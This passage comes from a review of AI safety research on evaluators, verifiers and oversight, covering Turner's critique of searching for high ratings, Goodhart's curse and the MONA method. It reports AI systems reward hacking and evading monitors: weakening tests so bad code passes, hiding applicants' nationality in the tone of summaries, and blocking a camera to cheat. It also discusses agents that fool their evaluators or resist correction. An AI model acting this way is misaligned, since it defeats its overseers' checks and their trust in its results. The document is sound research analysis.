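Reddy and Karmakar cite a 2024 experiment in which models trained to convince a weaker verifier wrote reasoning that was easier for people to check. Their own experiments suggest that persuasion may not be the main danger, and that a debate would have to expose errors nobody had tried to hide. When they instructed a language model to write programs that would mislead a judge, it failed to raise the judge's scores. But when they searched through honestly written programs for those the judge overrated, they found gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the real result.

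Discussion between people has had mixed results. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one pair's preferences matched those of the other pair, whose discussion they hadn't heard:

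| Judgments | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

The paper reports an improvement from 53% to 68%, but this increase combines the effect of discussion with the effect of keeping only confident judgments. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement. The increase among confident judgments comes from only about 70 comparisons at each stage, so it could be partly chance. The discussions did reveal some simple mistakes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal.

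### Expert judgment

Baig and colleagues used the confident judgments to build a benchmark, also called TASTE, of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one to the other. The best AI model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from chance.

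The researchers estimated human performance at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took one score for each proposal from people who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, and compared the two. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A search makes many comparisons, so the difference between a judge that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 77% of the time can become large. If eight proposals compete in a knockout tournament, the best one has to win three comparisons in a row. The 60% judge would choose it 22% of the time, the 77% judge 46% of the time, and random selection 12.5% of the time.

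Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

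Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Two other models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

AI judges did better in another comparison. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from six AI systems. Their scores correlated with one another at .57 on average, and scores from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correlated with theirs at .59. This result may differ from TASTE's because ideas from six systems vary more in quality than proposals from a single system, which makes them easier to tell apart. Both experts and AI judges had the most trouble agreeing on whether an idea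 was sound.

Scores that look accurate can still be a poor guide for search. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges could give research proposals scores close to a human panel's average without ranking them in the same order. If the panel gives three proposals 3, 4 and 5, a judge that gives them 5, 4 and 3 has the same average but ranks the panel's lowest-scored proposal first.

All these studies treat expert opinion as the standard, and experts can be wrong even when a question has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right when it could search the web and run programs.

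The researchers initially marked several of those answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case.

As AI systems improve, a disagreement with an expert becomes less likely to mean that the AI is wrong. Suppose experts make mistakes on 4% of problems and the AI on 2%, but never on the same problem. They will disagree on 6% of problems, and the expert will be wrong two-thirds of the time when they do. Disagreements are therefore worth investigating, but a grader who always sides with the expert will get most of them wrong.

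This method can't detect errors that the expert and the AI share, because their answers match and nobody rechecks them. That could have happened in TheoPhysEval, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

### What is unmeasured in robotics

Robot researchers face most of these difficulties at once. A camera may not show whether a drawer is fully closed, and a real test takes time and can break the robot. Wan and colleagues found that the faster a verifier is and the fewer resources it uses, the less informative its score is about whether the robot did the task.

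Researchers usually test such a verifier by measuring how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of recordings. They seldom report how often the people were wrong, or how uncertain the agreement rate is. For example, if a verifier agrees with people on 90 of 100 recordings, its true rate of agreement could be from about 83% to 94%.

A verifier's error rate also depends on the kind of recording. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real video and video generated by a model of the robot's world. Wan and colleagues audited 13 resources and found two that used generated video to compare policies without measuring the verifier's errors on such video.

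The largest gap in the evidence is about search. The survey's agreement rates and improvements in trained policies all came from candidates not selected to fool the verifier. Robotics has no shared benchmark for how easily a search can exploit a verifier. It also lacks measurements, which exist for language models, of how far a policy can be optimized before its true performance falls.

Error margins have the same weakness. A developer can measure a verifier's errors on a set of test recordings and add a margin wide enough to cover, for example, 90% of them. This margin is reliable only while later recordings resemble the test set. When a policy is trained against the verifier, it shifts towards behaviour the verifier overrates, so the margin may no longer cover the errors.

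Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the verifier's errors on recordings from the start and end of training, and searching for failures it accepts. The software for the panel test already exists, so researchers could run the test in simulation now.

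## Should an AI search for the plans its evaluator rates highest?

Pessimism, retraining and audits keep the design in which a program searches for whatever its evaluator scores highest, and are meant to limit the damage. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody should use this design for an AI that plans its own actions in the real world and plans better than people do.

### Siren worlds

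Stuart Armstrong described one older form of the argument in 2014. He imagined asking a malicious, superintelligent AI to design future worlds for people to inspect, with a guarantee that any world they approve will become real. The AI can do harm only through its choice of design, so it designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides enormous suffering. It can easily hide the suffering because a whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks.

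Armstrong then considered a case without the AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world for the one that best passes inspection could find them even if nobody had designed them. The search could also find "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but where everything serves to impress the inspectors. A world of puppets that do nothing but tell a hypothetical observer how happy they are would probably score higher than a world of happy people, who also do other things.

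Armstrong's remedy was to search less. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to only about 34 million possible futures, which he thought too few to include a marketing world by accident. In reply to a reader, he supposed that one random world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search of 10^110 random worlds would then include about 10^10 acceptable ones and have about a 1 in 10^10 chance of including a bad one that passes inspection. A search of 10^130 worlds would include about 10^10 bad ones that pass inspection.

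This remedy works only if siren worlds, meaning bad worlds that pass inspection, are much rarer than good ones. If they are more common, any search large enough to find a good world will probably find a siren world too.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose V is what people really value and U is the approximation an AI has learned. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that the AI can do harm without ill will just by looking for very high values of U, because U is especially likely to exceed V there.

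In one of the essay's examples, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent estimates their value with a standard error of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, with a standard error of 100. The agent will pick one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, because at least one of their five noisy estimates will usually be higher than all the estimates for the good actions.

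Making an AI cautious wherever it is unsure what people value can stop protecting them once the AI becomes certain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose designers define human values as whatever a certain procedure finds in human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what the procedure would find, so it takes notice when people shout at it to stop. Later it scans a brain, and the badly written procedure returns the answer that people most want heroin. The AI is now certain of the procedure's answer, so the shouting gives it no new information about that answer.

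According to the essay, nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions under which the curse occurs. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors gives one set of conditions.

### Turner's premises and the measured cases

Turner begins by counting the possible plans. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 100 steps has 10^100 plans, and each further step multiplies that number by ten.

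He then argues that any evaluator people could realistically build will enormously overrate some of those plans. His example is a team of simulated, enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Human minds have weaknesses, so some plan will contain a sequence of actions that impairs the whole team's thinking and makes them report a huge number.

The measured cases support a weaker version of this premise. KataGo and AlphaFold are both excellent on ordinary inputs, but KataGo rated lost positions as nearly certain wins, and AlphaFold gave high confidence to protein sequences that almost never worked. No experiment can show that every evaluator has such errors, though, and a sound proof checker has none for the property it tests.

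Turner was about 95% confident that an equally capable planner could exploit any evaluator people train, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the evaluator were somewhat more capable than the planner. He thinks that when a planner can study its evaluator and look for weaknesses, we can't rely on the common hope that judging a plan is easier than producing one.

His next premise is that an agent seeking a high rating will look for exactly the plans that its evaluator overrates most. But a search for high scores doesn't always lead to the evaluator's worst errors. An ordinary search found AlphaFold's errors, but researchers found KataGo's only after training an adversary, and the drafting program's evaluator showed no sign of overrating the rare teams that search chose. None of these programs could read its evaluator's code and reason about how to fool it, as Turner's agent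 could, so they are weak evidence about the agents that worry him most.

Turner concludes from these premises that the design works against itself, because one part of the system searches for ways to fool the evaluator while the designers try to prevent this. He also points out that a robust evaluator seems no easier to build for a simple goal, such as making diamonds, than for a complicated one, such as human values. He takes this as a sign that the problem is the design rather than the goals.

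Turner also doubts that choosing at random among the top-rated plans would help. A trick that requires few specific steps appears in far more plans than one that requires many. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, a trick that fixes 20 steps leaves 80 free, so it appears in 10^80 plans. If every honest way of earning a top rating fixes 60 steps, each appears in only 10^40 plans. Armstrong's remedy works only if honest plans outnumber those that use tricks, and nobody knows whether they do in practice.

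### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating for diamonds

Turner's alternative depends on the difference between an agent that aims to make diamonds and one that aims to have its diamond-making rated highly. He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version the boy cares about working hard, while in the other he cares only about how his mother would rate his plans.

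At first, both boys study. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she unknowingly rates plans more highly if they involve spending time near the teacher. The boy studies a little less and spends more time at the gym. As he grows more intelligent, he finds more quirks in her judgment, until his plans have nothing to do with school. The first boy may find the same quirks, but he has no reason to use them.

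Charles Foster, who had given Turner feedback on the essay, distinguished agents by what their decisions depend on. Suppose a plan would produce no diamonds but get the highest possible rating. An agent that chooses plans by whether they will produce diamonds would reject it, while one that chooses plans by how the evaluator would rate them would carry it out. Foster argued that to make the first agent safe, its designers only have to give it the intended aim, while the second agent's designers also have to build an evaluator it can't exploit.

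Turner objects only to some uses of evaluators. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but his aim is a good day. Turner's warning would apply to him only if his whole aim were to find the possible plan that he would rate as the most fun. Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse affects such everyday choices, but expects its effects to be small.

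Best-of-N selects only by score, so it fits Turner's description, though it chooses among N candidates rather than all possible plans.

### Whether instilling the right aim is any easier

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind called Turner's argument important but asked how anyone would give an AI the right aim. Suppose a trainer rewards an AI for making diamonds, but one day mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real one and rewards that too. The AI may learn to aim for pictures. When it later fills the world with them, it isn't fooling any evaluator, but the trainer is no better off, because the mistake happened while the AI was learning instead of while it was planning.

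Turner's approach might still help. Suppose one plan in a million fools the evaluator. If a trainer uses the evaluator on 10,000 random plans, there is a 1% chance that any of them fools it. An agent that later searches 10 million plans for the highest rating will almost certainly find one that does. But training is also a search for whatever the evaluator rewards, and training a very capable AI could involve far more than 10,000 plans.

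Turner replied that an aim doesn't have to be perfect. People love their mothers in many slightly different ways, and no single way is correct. If an AI's liking for diamonds is a little weaker than intended, or is missing in some situations, it may still make plenty of diamonds. Shah answered that the danger is an AI that values the wrong thing, rather than one whose liking for diamonds has gaps. An AI that has learned to value "pretty, transparent rocks" will pursue them as effectively as any other goal, and could cover the universe in clear quartz.

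Turner and Shah also disagreed about how much safety comes from considering few plans. Turner said that he usually considers at most three. Shah replied that those three didn't come up at random, so we need to ask what produced them. AlphaZero's training supports Shah's point. After many rounds of learning from search, the few moves to which the policy gives high probability already reflect the evaluator's estimates, including the mistaken ones.

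Foster argued that both designs face the problem of instilling an aim, but only the one that searches for high ratings also needs an evaluator that nobody can exploit. Shah thought that both problems come from the difficulty of accurately judging what the AI produces, so anyone who could do that well enough to instill the right aim would already have most of a robust evaluator. Shah conceded that this reasoning was loose, since an 80% solution might be enough for training while a search for high ratings might need 99%.

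By the end, Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, though he still preferred to instill the aim directly. Shah leaned towards ratings for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because the evaluator can reply that it needs more time to think. No experiment has compared two equally capable agents that differ only in this design choice, so Turner's recommendation depends most on the premise with the least evidence.

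### Whether reflection can protect the evaluator

Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, suggested a more careful evaluator. Given 5,000 years to judge a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at it. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would return an error. Turner answered that this helps only if the whole procedure is robust against every possible plan.

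Turner expects reflection to help an agent that wants diamonds. The agent loses diamonds whenever a plan fools it, so it has a reason to avoid ideas that might manipulate it. An agent that wants high ratings has a reason to seek out such ideas, because a plan that fools the evaluator gets a high rating.

Dai wasn't convinced. People also care about things directly, yet they fall for scams and join cults, sometimes after sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI that thinks as much as a whole society might encounter just as many dangerous ideas. He also worried that an AI that holds back from searching for the best plan would lose to one that doesn't. Turner disagreed. He thought a full search wastes effort defending against plans that a sensible agent would never consider. But he agreed that, given the example of religions and ideologies, dangerous ideas seemed more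 common than he had thought.

Shah questioned whether the agent that wants ratings is working against itself. If it wants a high rating, a plan that earns one without any diamonds is a success by its own standards. The conflict is between the agent and the people who built it. Shah argued that people would have the same conflict with an agent that had learned the wrong aim directly, and Foster agreed that he had claimed too much on this point.

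### Byrnes on learned values in brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the human brain might behave, objected that Turner had conflated two claims. The first is that an agent picks the plans its evaluator favours, which for people means little more than that they do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent's goal is the feeling of approval itself, which is true only of hedonists. Turner replied that he had meant to criticise only the second kind of agent, and blamed his own unclear writing for the confusion.

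The agent in Byrnes's account has a world model that predicts what will happen, a planner that proposes actions, and a learned value function that scores them. Suppose someone puts on his shoes to buy candy. At first, picturing himself eating it ten minutes later motivates him. After many trips, he values putting on the shoes in itself and does it without picturing the candy. The value function can also score ideas, so a student might learn from experience when differentiating both sides of an equation is worth trying.

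Rewards keep changing the learned value function while the agent is in use. When the agent does something bad, the learning process lowers the value of whatever made the action attractive. Such an agent might come to want reward for its own sake, as hedonists do, but it doesn't have to. It might also learn values that its designers never intended and then have a reason to prevent further corrections. One critic doubted that an agent would need to keep learning in this way, because large language models can pick up new ideas within a conversation without changing their parameters.

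Byrnes presents this as a kind of AI that people may well build, not as a safe design. He suggests that it could do nothing when every available action has a negative value, and could include a detector that gives a negative value to anything that might lead to catastrophe. He admits that the detector would have to catch every such case. It would therefore need the same robustness that Turner doubts any evaluator can have.

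### Replacing search with amplified judgment

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* proposes keeping AlphaGo Zero's training loop but replacing the tree search inside it with something more like careful thought, which the policy learns to imitate. A system that answers questions might break a hard question into parts, call itself on each part, and combine the answers. Training then teaches it to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from the improved system.

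Christiano's reason is close to Turner's. A tree search that pursues a simple goal in the real world would not preserve a policy's good intentions. Letting the policy think for longer might preserve them, if they were good enough to begin with.

Readers pointed out that amplified judgment has no equivalent of the result of a Go game. Even a simulated game between two bad players ends with a winner, and that result keeps the evaluator tied to reality. Without one, errors in the loop can add up. If a question splits into ten parts and each answer is independently right 99% of the time, all ten are right about 90% of the time. If each part splits into ten again, all hundred are right only about 37% of the time. One wrong part need not make the final answer wrong, but training would teach the next version whatever errors remain.

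Another reader doubted that the training step could be both safe and competitive. This reader guessed that a developer using this method would have only a 5% chance of building a safe, highly capable system in at most twice the time it would take without restrictions, and a 60% chance of doing so in at most a hundred times as long. Based on these guesses, making the system safe might greatly increase development time.

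### Training on forecasts of each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that researchers have tested. Shah, who had defended evaluators against Turner, was the senior author. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for everything that happens later. MONA rewards it only for

immediate reward + approval

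where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still make long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current step, for example by making a bad action look good.

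The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

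In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, in two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more gloomily than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

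The monitor itself had little effect. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The remaining setting was a small grid on which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, unless the agent blocks its view so that it can push in a second. The MONA agent pushed in one box, but it began to block the camera when the researchers let it optimize over more future steps. With noise added to the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but at some horizons it still did well without cheating.

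### Where the overseer's forecast comes from

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the outcome as the approval score. The model being trained learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal. They would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

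In practice the forecast will often come from a learned evaluator, so its reliability matters here too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on the camera task with two small learned models. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating. Approval was the first prediction minus the second.

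| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned forecasts never cheated, but it rarely did the task, so this is weak evidence about whether it would cheat once it became competent. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The first two rows come from the published data for those original experiments.

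MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, although short-sighted training leaves it far fewer ways to cheat. Developers can make each step small enough to judge, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a small step.

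The method also has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn AlphaGo's move 37, because the best human players didn't see its value in advance. In Go, this limitation would bring no benefit, since the result of the game shows whether a surprising move was good. In a task with no such result, a plan its overseer doesn't understand may be excellent or may only exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which.
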